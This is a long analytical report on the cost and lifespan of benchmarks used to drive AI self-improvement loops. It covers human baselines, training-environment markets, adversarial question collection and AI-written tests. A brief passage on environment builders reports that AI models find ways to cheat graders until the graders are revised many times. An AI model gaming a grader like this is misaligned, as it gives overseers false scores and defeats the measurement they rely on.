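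Some attempts also can't be used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports baselines that the research organisation METR collected from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same environment as the AI agents, had their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts. It dropped failures, attempts that used forbidden AI tools, and some attempts at tasks outside the study. If the same share of work on the 32-hour tasks were usable, 3,200 usable hours would take about 5,100 hours of work, though the total could be lower because people who fail may give up early.

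A self-improvement loop could skip most of this expense, because it compares each version of a system with other versions, not with people. It still needs a way to check that its tasks are possible. When no model can solve a task, a person's success at it is good evidence that the task is hard rather than broken.

Grading is a bigger problem for a self-improvement loop, because every new candidate has to be graded. A loop that tested 80 candidates on 60 tasks each would be roughly the scale of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench. People grading the answers at GDPval's pace would need about 8,700 hours, which would cost about $410,000 at the same average wage. The actual run, which was graded automatically, cost about $22,000 in total.

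### What AI companies pay for training tasks

The best evidence that money is available is what AI companies pay for reinforcement learning environments, which they buy mainly for training. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in and around the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter and found that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. Copies of ordinary websites cost about $20,000 each, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as a shared licence.

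Total spending is less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices per task, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. But *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's actual spending with vendors of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year. Both figures could be right, since companies don't always spend what they discuss, and they also build environments themselves.

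Sales figures show a large market, though they cover more than environments. Mercor, a firm that hires experts to train and evaluate AI models, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% of it came from companies that make AI models. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $400 million for those six months.

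Snorkel AI, which sells training data and environments, grew even faster. 中财网's *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元* (2026) reports that Snorkel's annualised revenue rose from about $20 million to over $350 million in a year. Its experts design the scenarios and scoring rules, and AI models do much of the checking. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

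Little of this money is spent on measurement. An employee at an environment company told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. But environments have the same parts as benchmarks, so the market shows what happens when customers will pay a lot for such tasks.

Supply has grown quickly, but quality has been hard to maintain. One founder said it was difficult to manage experts and check their work, but not especially difficult to find them. Another said the company's revenue was limited only by how fast it could make good enough tasks. Buyers worry that contractors will have a language model do the work. Builders may also have to revise a grader many times before models stop finding ways to cheat it, and each revision takes time even when there is money to pay for more of them.

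### Epoch AI's reply to the pessimists

Some AI safety researchers fear that building benchmarks is becoming impractical, since a test may cost millions of dollars and stay useful for a year or less. On Epoch AI's podcast in 2026, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, and Tom Adamczewski, a benchmark engineer there, argued that this view is too pessimistic. Their jobs give them a stake in the answer, but also first-hand knowledge of the work.

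Adamczewski accepts that testing more impressive abilities costs more, but expects costs and benefits to rise roughly together, because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. If every other benchmark had saturated, the one that still worked would be extremely valuable.

Burnham suggests comparing benchmark budgets with AI companies' revenue, and the companies' spending on computing gives a similar sense of scale. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026. A new million-dollar benchmark every month would add less than 0.1% to that, so money looks like a minor obstacle for a self-improvement loop at a large AI company. Academic groups don't have that kind of budget, so independent measurement could become unaffordable long before the companies' own testing does.

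Burnham also says that a benchmark can be useful even if models have saturated it by its release, because people then learn that AI has progressed further than they thought. That is a fair defence of benchmarks as measurements, but a saturated benchmark doesn't help a self-improvement loop.

The podcast's host raised a harder objection, that six months of work on a benchmark may be wasted if models improve too much before it's finished. Burnham would start by giving a model a sample task to see how far it gets. The builders could then publish a few of the harder tasks while they write the rest, and drop the project if models solve them. This would limit the wasted work, but it wouldn't produce a replacement benchmark any sooner.

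Adamczewski divides the work into parts that can happen at the same time, which more people can speed up, and parts that can't. Adamczewski was the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models recreate existing programs, and thinks three engineers would have built it much faster. It is less clear whether a team of 20 would gain as much from growing to 50 or 100.

AI can speed up the rest of the work. When pressed for a number, Adamczewski guessed that AI had doubled the speed of the work, but noted that METR's research shows people are bad at estimating this. Burnham gave a similar answer for a set of unsolved maths problems that Epoch AI was collecting, though AI's help varied because each contributor wrote a separate program to check solutions.

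Burnham and Adamczewski both found AI less helpful with ideas. Burnham says the main bottleneck for the maths collection is thinking of problems, because each must be unsolved, interesting and easy to check by computer. AI systems had not suggested many good ones. Adamczewski says they also lacked taste in choosing programs for MirrorCode, although they could produce long lists for a person to pick from and newer models were improving. Many mathematicians can contribute problems at once, but Burnham reviews every problem, which creates another bottleneck.

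This limits how much AI can shorten a project. Suppose a benchmark takes six months, including two spent finding and choosing problems. Making everything else twice as fast would cut the total to four months. Even if the rest took no time, the project would still take two months.

### When extra teams stop helping

Lead time becomes a limit when models master a benchmark before one team can build the next. As a simplified example, suppose a benchmark takes six months to build. If models master it 18 months after its design, it lasts 12 months after release, so one team can easily finish the next one in time. If models master it nine months after its design, it lasts only three months. One team would then leave three months without a usable benchmark, but two teams with staggered schedules could release a new one every three months.

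If a benchmark takes B months to build and models master it D months after its design, it is useful for D − B months. To have each replacement ready in time, B/(D − B) teams are needed, rounded up.

| Months from design to mastery | Useful life with a 6-month build | Teams needed | Useful life with a 3-month build | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 months | 1 | 15 months | 1 |
| 9 | 3 months | 2 | 6 months | 1 |
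| 7 | 1 month | 6 | 4 months | 1 |
| 6 | none | no number is enough | 3 months | 1 |

When D falls to six months, every team releases a benchmark that models have already mastered. Hiring more teams helps only if it also shortens each project. Teams have to work faster or test abilities that models will take longer to master. Doubling their speed, which Adamczewski guesses AI has done, would let a single team keep up even in the last row.

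Aiming further ahead risks setting tasks that every version fails, but builders can reduce this risk by mixing difficulties. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested including some tasks the model never solves, some it solves 5% of the time and some it solves 30% of the time. As training continues and the model starts solving the impossible tasks, the lab can drop those it solves about 70% of the time. The mixture gives a useful signal at the start and lasts longer than a set of equally hard tasks, but someone has to write tasks for abilities no model has yet shown.

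Build times are not always published, but a few months seems common even for fairly simple material. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding relevant text and images, took three months to annotate and check. Each annotator had about 50 questions at ten minutes each, or a little over eight hours of work, so most of the three months must have gone on other things, such as checking or coordination. *OpenCUA* (2025), a collection of computer-use tasks for training, took part-time workers six months to annotate 22,000 tasks, at a total cost of about $32,000. By contrast, the automated system in *MMBench-Live* (2026) can update an existing benchmark of questions about images in one to two hours for about $30, with about 96% of the answers correct.

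At the recent pace of AI progress, one or two teams per field would usually be enough to replace benchmarks as models master them. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months after release and ARC-AGI-3 lasted six, so a single team that could build a benchmark in six months could have replaced either one. Software is a worrying exception, because models mastered many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release, as in the table's last row, even though Adamczewski had expected the benchmark to be very hard. Self-improvement loops like the Darwin Gödel Machine depend on coding tasks, so they may run short of good targets sooner than other systems.

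A faster loop would leave much less time to build each benchmark. If Tier 4 had taken six months to build, models would have mastered it 20 months after its design. If AI progress were ten times as fast, they would have been able to master it after two months, before even a three-month project could finish. Builders would need to become several times faster, well beyond the doubling that Adamczewski guesses.

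However, a loop can start using each task as soon as someone has written and checked it, without waiting for the whole benchmark, so the delay that matters may be days or weeks instead of months. Many people could write tasks in parallel, with AI doing most of the programming. The pace would then depend on how quickly they could find good ideas and how many tasks reviewers like Burnham could check in a week.

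## Targets that have no fixed ceiling

A self-improvement loop could avoid the race with benchmark builders if a few of its targets lasted for years. A target might last that long if builders can keep making its tasks larger, its score has no stated maximum, or it consists of problems nobody has solved.

### Rebuilding ever larger programs

MirrorCode gives a model the documentation for an existing program and a copy that it can run but not read. The model has to write a new program that behaves exactly like the original. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski said the attraction was being able to increase the difficulty while keeping the same setup. The programs could range from utilities of 10 or 100 lines to projects the size of the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

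Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's on every test. The model never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

Adamczewski did not say how many of the early tasks models had mastered before release, but said that models could by then rebuild a 16,000-line program that converts a simple text format into web pages. They had not managed to rebuild Pkl, a programming language from Apple with roughly 100,000 lines of code, even with up to a billion tokens.

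*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) reported preliminary results in April, and the full benchmark came out that summer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026) quotes the builders' estimate that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. At that rate, 26 points a year, models would reach 100% on the current 25 programs in less than two years.

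Larger programs do seem to give models room to improve again. The highest score is only 4.3% on Mercor's *ProgramBench*, a similar test whose 100 tasks go up to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. But models could still run out of larger programs quickly. Going from 16,000 lines to 10 million takes about nine doublings, so if the largest program that models could rebuild doubled in size every four months, they would reach 10 million lines in about three years. With progress ten times as fast, they would reach it in under four months, and there are few larger programs to copy.

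The time each test takes is a more immediate problem for a self-improvement loop. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, in 14 hours for $251, while a single run on one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600. If a loop made 80 changes one after another, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, testing each new version would take about 47 days on gotree and more than four years on the 19-day task.

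The best gotree rebuilds passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which the strict rule counts as a failure. It would help if a loop instead gave partial credit, scoring each version by the share of tests it passes within a few hours.

Larger programs also test much the same ability as smaller ones. Adamczewski thinks models can keep working on these tasks for so long because the specification is precise enough for them to track their progress. A loop that progressed to programs as large as the Linux kernel might still handle vague requests badly. The simple curriculum that failed on POET's hardest courses also raised difficulty by enlarging the same few obstacles.

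### Speed records and similar scores

Once a rebuilt program behaves exactly like the original, its MirrorCode score can't rise any further, but the program could still run faster. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*, Epoch AI recommends several optimization measures because a model that reaches the human level on them can still score higher. AlgoTune gives an AI system a working numerical program and scores how many times faster the system can make it. ALE-Bench uses contest problems, such as planning delivery routes, where contestants look for a good solution because finding the best one is impractical. PostTrainBench gives an agent a small language model that has had only its first stage of training, has the agent train it further, and scores the resulting model on a set of tests.

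The human baseline on PostTrainBench is 51.1%, the score of the versions trained by the small models' own developers. Epoch AI sees "no reason to stop" there. But the score is an average over ordinary benchmarks, so it can't go above 100%, and a small model would probably stop improving well before that.

A training-speed record has no such maximum, but the training time has a floor. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time on eight Nvidia chips. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025, a 15-fold gain. Another 15-fold gain would bring it under 12 seconds. The running times of AlgoTune's programs have a floor too, since most of the programs must at least read their input.

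A loop that optimizes a program's speed would stop getting useful scores before the program reached its minimum runtime. Suppose the fastest possible version takes 10 seconds and the current one takes 11. If each good edit removes a tenth of the remaining gap, the first saves 0.1 seconds and the eighth saves less than 0.05. If random variation in the timings hides differences that small, the scores no longer separate good edits from useless ones, just as on a saturated benchmark. The loop could time each version more often, but halving the error takes four times as many runs.

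These targets still suit a loop better than most others. Eighty three-minute training runs take four hours, compared with 47 days for the gotree example. No answer key can leak, although a model may have read about other people's tricks. Faster training also helps a loop that improves AI, even if the skill doesn't carry over to anything else.

### Unsolved problems that a program can check

FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's collection of unsolved maths problems, each with a program, called a verifier, that checks solutions. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can check a grid almost instantly because there are only about 223,000 pairs of rows to compare.

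The collection reached 50 problems at the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's changelog, a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution to the Hadamard problem in August and credited Claude and three people. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. A day earlier, it had marked a problem about a symmetry group called M23 as solved by humans, because the mathematicians involved couldn't separate their own reasoning from the AI's. By September, people directing AI had solved several problems that they probably couldn't have solved without it, so Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label.

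Epoch AI removed two other problems from the collection because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions, and another because any counterexample might be too large for the verifier to check. Builders of an ordinary benchmark can test the verifier on a known solution, but these problems have none. Epoch AI also dropped the subject of its *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019, after deciding that the problem wasn't notable enough.

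A loop would also learn very little from most unsolved problems. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). A model that could solve a problem once in a hundred tries would fail all four runs 96% of the time, and the problem would look impossible.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving two of the 68 problems, with one attempt at each and a limit of $300 per problem. Epoch AI then made further attempts, many with larger budgets. Astra solved two problems on every attempt, three on only some attempts, and the other 63 on none. A loop comparing slightly different versions of Astra would therefore have to rely mostly on three problems to tell them apart. One pass through the benchmark cost about $20,000, so scoring 80 versions would cost about $1.6 million, more than 70 times as much as the Darwin Gödel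 Machine's whole run on SWE-bench.

Some open problems could give a more gradual score. One in Epoch AI's collection is about elliptic curves with large rank. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank is a whole number that reflects how plentiful its solutions are. A self-improvement loop could turn this problem into an optimization target by scoring each version of the AI on the highest rank it reached.

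### Are the open problems running out?

Unlike a speed record, an open problem stops being a target once someone solves it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. If 32 more were resolved every six months, the other 68 would last about 13 months. If 32% of the remaining problems were resolved every six months instead, about 15 would be left after two more years.

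The remaining problems are probably harder, but they may still be solved soon. In early October 2026, OpenAI published a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis.

Famous problems don't represent open problems as a whole, though, because they attract the most effort. The site Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems that people can set their own AI agents to work on. Only 1,939 of them, about 3%, have the Lean statement that a program needs to check a proof. Someone would have to translate the rest into Lean before a self-improvement loop could use them with the same checker, and an error in the translation would change the problem.

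*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release included results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the company had given its model. OpenAI described 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. At that rate, one pass over the Left to Solve list would leave about 54,000 problems unsolved.

But those 54,000 would be the problems the model had just failed to solve. A loop needs problems that its current version solves some of the time, and even a large stock may contain few of these. Each stronger version would sometimes solve problems that the previous one couldn't, but it would quickly use these up.

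The mathematician Terence Tao thinks good open problems could become scarce even though anyone can make up new ones, much as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water (Tao, 2026). Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but most such questions lead to no further insight, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from trying them. A self-improvement loop has less need for insight than a mathematician does, since a dull problem may still show which version of the system is better, but problems that are too easy or too hard don't help it either.

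Mathematicians may also become less willing to publish their best problems. Anderson (2026) warns in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that "an open problem list is a bullseye painted on your field." Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. That gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions to themselves. AI companies could still pay for private problems, as they do for other tasks.

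Using up the easier problems helps show which ones are really hard. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems, hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a difficult, interesting core, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). By July 24, 2026, the catalogue listed 555 of its 1,217 problems as solved, according to MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas*. Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős from those still open in August.

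### What a loop can afford to give up

Burnham proposes creating new benchmarks by giving up at least one feature of the old ones: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or human superiority (experts can still do the tasks better than AI). But Burnham was writing about measurement, and some of these features are much harder to give up in a self-improvement loop.

The restriction to text-only questions is the easiest to drop, because a question about a picture can still have one right answer that a computer can check instantly. But image-based benchmarks also have a maximum score, and Epoch AI thinks visual reasoning is improving rapidly, so using them would only delay the point when models reach the ceiling.

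Long tasks delay every decision about which versions to keep. A self-improvement loop could test every version on short tasks and reserve the long ones for its best candidates, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its extra SWE-bench tasks. Most versions would then get a score within minutes or hours, and only a few would need days. But the short tasks might eliminate a version that would have done unusually well on long ones.

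Easy grading is the feature a self-improvement loop needs most. One of Burnham's suggestions is to see whether an AI system can win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference, but a conference gives out awards once a year, and a loop may need a score several times a day.

A loop that gives up human superiority loses a person's solution as evidence that the task is possible, though scoring is no slower or more expensive. The loss is serious for unsolved problems, where a long run of zero scores may mean that the system is too weak, the verifier is broken or no solution exists. It matters much less for a speed record, because the current record shows that the task is possible and any faster run counts as progress.

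## Collecting new test questions by searching for model failures

Benchmark builders usually have to guess how hard to make their questions. Adversarial collection replaces the guess with a search for questions that a current model gets wrong. The usual procedure repeats four steps:

1. A person writes a question and immediately sees the model's answer.
2. If the model is wrong, other people check that the question is clear and the writer's answer is right.
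3. The organisers keep the questions that pass as new test questions, and often as training data too.
4. They train the model on the new data or replace it with a better one, then start the next round.

Each round starts from a stronger model, so the questions get harder as the models improve. If this could go on indefinitely, a self-improvement loop would always have a target slightly beyond its current ability. POET similarly discarded obstacle courses that were too easy or too hard for its walkers, but here people invent the challenges.

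### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. They hoped to create a "moving post" for language models instead of a benchmark that would eventually saturate.

Online workers received a passage and one of the three labels. They had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would mislabel. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The passage implies this, but the model labelled the statement "neither". Workers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds.

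| Round | Model to fool | Statements that fooled it | Average time to find one | Final RoBERTa model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.3 minutes | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 5.9 minutes | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training | 8.6% | 4.7 minutes | 44.4% |

The last column shows scores for a model trained on the data from all three rounds. Random guessing would score 33%, and the same model scored 92.6% on SNLI, an older benchmark for the same task. The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On the third round's Wikipedia passages alone, only 6.9% of statements fooled the model.

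So people kept finding new test questions for three rounds, and finding a failure always took less than twice as long as at the start. But the search becomes less productive as models improve. In the second round, people had to write about 12 statements for each failure they found. If only 0.8% of statements exposed a failure, they would have to write about 125.

### Dynabench

Facebook's AI researchers then built a public website for adversarial collection, which Meta AI announced in *Introducing Dynabench* (September 2020). *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the site's first four tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech.

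The hate speech project ran for four rounds and used trained analysts instead of casual online workers. The model misclassified 43.9% of the 41,255 entries they collected. Models from later rounds made fewer errors. The last one scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and outperformed the models that HateCheck's developers had tested.

Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 for examples in two ordinary datasets. They expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool, but thought the resulting benchmarks might last long enough to justify it.

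The system described in *Dynatask* (2022) later made the platform easier to use by letting researchers set up a new task with a short configuration file. Facebook handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for benchmarks of computing hardware. When MLCommons announced a working group to develop it, the platform had over 1,800 registered users, who had contributed more than 500,000 examples. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* sets out a plan to add three tasks a year and lists finding sustainable funding among the group's goals.

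### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three or four rounds can't show whether the method keeps working. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds, and kept this feasible by using only ten passages. One group of workers wrote statements without a model to fool, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and a round took about a day.

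The researchers then trained models on each group's statements and tested them on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool any model. The model trained on ordinary data did best for the first four rounds, but by round 20 the model trained on the third group's statements made 26% fewer errors than it did.

The third group's statements cost about twice as much each, but they were more varied and contained fewer clues to the correct label. A model given only the statement, without the passage, guessed the label correctly 75.4% of the time in the ordinary data and 69.7% in the third group's data.

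This is good evidence that searching for failures can produce better training data over many rounds, but it doesn't show that the improvement can continue indefinitely. The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because scores were levelling off, and their best model reached 84.4% on the expert test, below the 93.2% that people scored.

The gains also did not carry over to the passages in two outside tests of natural language inference, where all three trained models did about as well as the model they started from. This is not very surprising, since they had only ten passages to learn from, and the HateCheck result shows that gains from adversarial collection can sometimes extend to an independent test. But a self-improvement loop depends on such transfer, and more rounds on the same narrow material may not produce it.

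### When repeated rounds can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied how far repeated rounds could improve a model if everyone involved did their job well. Let D be the full range of cases that matter, each with a right answer, and let D₀ be the starting dataset. In each round:

1. Researchers train a model that errs on at most a share ε of the current dataset.
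2. Annotators find the cases in D that the model gets wrong.
3. The organisers build the next dataset by mixing D₀ in equal parts with the errors of each model so far.

At the end, all the models vote on each case, and the majority answer counts.

If ε is zero, three rounds are enough for a perfect result. Each new model is right on every case an earlier model got wrong, so at least two of the three are right on any case.

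With a small but positive ε, the models can share some mistakes. Suppose D₀ matches D. The first model then errs on at most ε of all cases. Its errors make up half of the second dataset, so the second model can repeat at most a share 2ε of them. The first two models therefore share mistakes on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of cases. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote can fail only where at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most

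2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

If each model errs on at most 5% of its dataset, the vote errs on at most 2.75% of cases. If each model's limit is 1%, the vote's limit falls to 0.11%.

Running more than three rounds may not help much. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however many rounds the organisers run, an unlucky series of models can leave the vote wrong on at least ε²/8 of cases. In their construction, each model makes mostly new mistakes but repeats a small set that all the models share. These shared mistakes are such a small part of each model's errors that the next model can repeat them and stay within its limit of ε. The vote can't correct them because every model gives the same wrong answer.

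This is a worst case, and the theorem allows other series of models to do much better. Later rounds could also remove many errors before progress stalled, because with ε at 5%, the limit of ε²/8 is about 0.03%, nearly 90 times lower than the 2.75% that three rounds guarantee. But in simulations with small image and language classifiers, the error did level off above zero after many rounds, even though the researchers had chosen data on which a perfect score was possible.

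The organisers can get a better guarantee by running the three-round procedure three times, adding each combined model's errors to the data for the next run, and then taking a vote among the three combined models. This takes nine rounds of annotation and reduces the error to the order of ε³. When ε is 5%, ε³ is a twentieth of ε², though the exact guarantee also depends on constant factors. The worst-case error is still at least ε³/2, and adding another layer would take 27 rounds.

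Searching for model failures also tends to collect questions with wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions have random labels, and the model errs on 1% of the rest. It will appear to fail about 25 of the randomly labelled questions and 9 or 10 of the others, so more than 70% of the failures annotators find will be spurious. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels is larger than ε, spurious failures can come to make up a substantial part of the dataset. Independent checkers can remove many of them, but only if they know the right answers.

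The theory keeps ε fixed, so in this respect the process it describes is less capable than a self-improvement loop, which could lower ε by finding a better way to train models. Halving ε would cut both 11ε² and ε²/8 to a quarter of their size. However, the theory also fixes D, so even if the process worked perfectly, it would end with a model that had mastered one task, and someone would have to choose the next one.

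### Odd questions and important ones

People who search for failures may find questions that are peculiar rather than important. According to Shirali and colleagues, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl worry that such questions will crowd out easier ones that a model also needs to get right. In an earlier question-answering study that Kiela and colleagues discuss, training only on adversarial questions made models worse at ordinary ones, but training on both kinds avoided this. MLCommons promotes the method but says that the data "often represents unusual corner cases" and recommends combining it with real-world examples.

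Kiela and colleagues suggest several other remedies. Organisers can have people write questions against several different models at once, so that one model's quirks matter less. They can keep the questions from earlier rounds, along with good static tests, in case new models forget old skills. They can also give writers a real sentence to edit, which in the sentiment project produced more varied language than asking them to invent one.

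The Adversarial NLI scores suggest that only a small part of the difficulty was specific to the model used to select the questions. XLNet, which nobody had used for that purpose, did slightly worse than RoBERTa on older benchmarks. But after training on the same data, it beat RoBERTa by 1.8 points on the second round and 3.9 points on the third, where workers had written questions to fool RoBERTa. XLNet still got only about half of those questions right.

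Selecting questions this way can also inflate the progress that a self-improvement loop measures. Suppose the current version always fails 50 of 1,000 candidate questions, gets another 100 right half the time, and always gets the rest right. One attempt at each will produce about 100 failures, which become the new benchmark. An identical copy would then score about 25%, because about 50 of the new questions are ones it gets right half the time. Recording the current version's score as zero would make this look like a large improvement. The loop should instead run the current version again on the new questions before comparing it with any successor.

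### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used failure search to find simple questions that leading models get wrong. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. A question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The researchers then wrote four variants of each question, and each variant had to make at least one of seven models fail.

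This produced 315 families of five questions. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of four people had solved the original question. They dropped another 115, or 46% of the families that had passed the human test, after an audit found problems such as ambiguous pictures, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. A search for failures can therefore turn up many faulty questions. They then removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families and 544 questions.

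The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of these questions correctly on a single try. Sixteen of the 18 models in the study came out after collection ended in July 2026, so by November a newer generation could already answer nearly all the questions. But the filter was lenient, since an original question qualified if five models gave even one wrong answer in 20 total attempts. The older models may therefore have been able to answer many of the original questions most of the time.

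People were less accurate than the best models. One person working without tools correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set.

Models have more room for improvement if they have to be right consistently. Kelly and colleagues count a family as solved only if the model gets all four questions right on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers. On this measure, the five best models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. If errors were spread evenly and independently across attempts, models that were right about 97% of the time would get 16 in a row only about 60% of the time. The five models do better because their errors are concentrated on a few questions.

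A stricter score can therefore keep a benchmark useful for longer without any new questions. But it helps a self-improvement loop less than the larger gap to a perfect score suggests, because the margin of error grows too. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.2 points short of a perfect score on single tries, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, and 7.6 points short on the consistency measure, with a margin of 4.3 points. Small improvements would still be hard to detect, and each version of the model would have to answer every question at least four times.

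The results also suggest that a failure may not reveal anything important, even if many models share it. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but got the other three questions wrong in only 11 of 324. Models from different companies shared the failure, so it wasn't specific to one model. But since the models could usually do what looked like the same task, the failure might be due to a peculiarity of that question.

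Kelly and colleagues argue that such errors matter because people need to be able to rely on AI for simple tasks, though they acknowledge that their questions are not a representative sample of everyday use. About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. Fixing these errors would make a model more useful in general, but would probably do little for a loop that improves AI by editing code. Someone therefore still has to decide which of the weaknesses found by failure search matter.

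A loop could instead search for failures in programming or AI research. Experts would then have to write and check the questions, and they might eventually fall behind the models. Kiela and colleagues report an early sign of this from the question-answering study. As the models got stronger, people took longer to find valid questions that the models answered incorrectly, and other people became worse at answering those questions. If the experts did fall behind, the loop would need either AI systems to write the questions or questions whose answers a computer could check.

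### New questions of the same difficulty

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench renew their questions for a different reason. Kelly and colleagues list them among tests designed to resist contamination, which happens when benchmark questions or answers get into a model's training data. A model can't have memorised the answer to a question written after its training ended. But a new question can be just as easy as the one it replaces, and both benchmarks saturated despite renewing their questions.

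Organisers can combine the two approaches by writing new questions regularly and keeping only those that current models fail. They can also keep most of the questions private. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions. They recommend refreshing tests like theirs continually, since people will expect models to do harder things reliably as AI improves.

Changing the questions makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Kiela and colleagues point out that machine translation researchers already accept this, because their annual competition uses new test sets. A self-improvement loop can avoid the problem by running its old and new versions on the same questions, though this requires testing the old version again.

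New questions that are only as hard as the old ones can still serve as held-out tasks, which show how much of a self-improvement loop's gain is specific to the old questions.

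## Benchmarks and graders written by AI systems

People may eventually be unable to write questions that AI models get wrong. AI systems could then take over writing the benchmark tasks, grading the answers and deciding what is worth testing. They already write some kinds of tasks for less than a dollar each. Their grading is useful, but someone has to check it against trusted examples. People still make most decisions about what to test.

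### Writing the questions

Researchers have used language models to write tests since at least 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. A model that writes a test may be unable to produce questions harder than those it can answer, and its answer key may be wrong.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom et al., 2024) dealt with both problems by giving the question writer, GPT-4, resources that the tested models lacked. For history questions, GPT-4 could read the relevant Wikipedia articles. For maths questions, it wrote Python code to compute each answer, while the tested models had to work without Python.

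The system also searched for difficult topics. In each of eight rounds, it proposed five topics, wrote questions on them, tested a model, and used the scores to propose harder topics. The best model got 44% of the resulting history questions wrong, compared with 10% of the history questions in MMLU. Each run cost about $15. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the answers, which is at the upper end of the usual error rates for datasets made by people.

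Much of this difficulty came from obscure facts or missing tools. One question was about the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried organic matter around the time of the Permian extinction. Another, in maths, was about the chance of rolling a 1 and then flipping tails. An agent in a self-improvement loop can usually run Python and may be able to search the web, so the question writer would lose its advantage.

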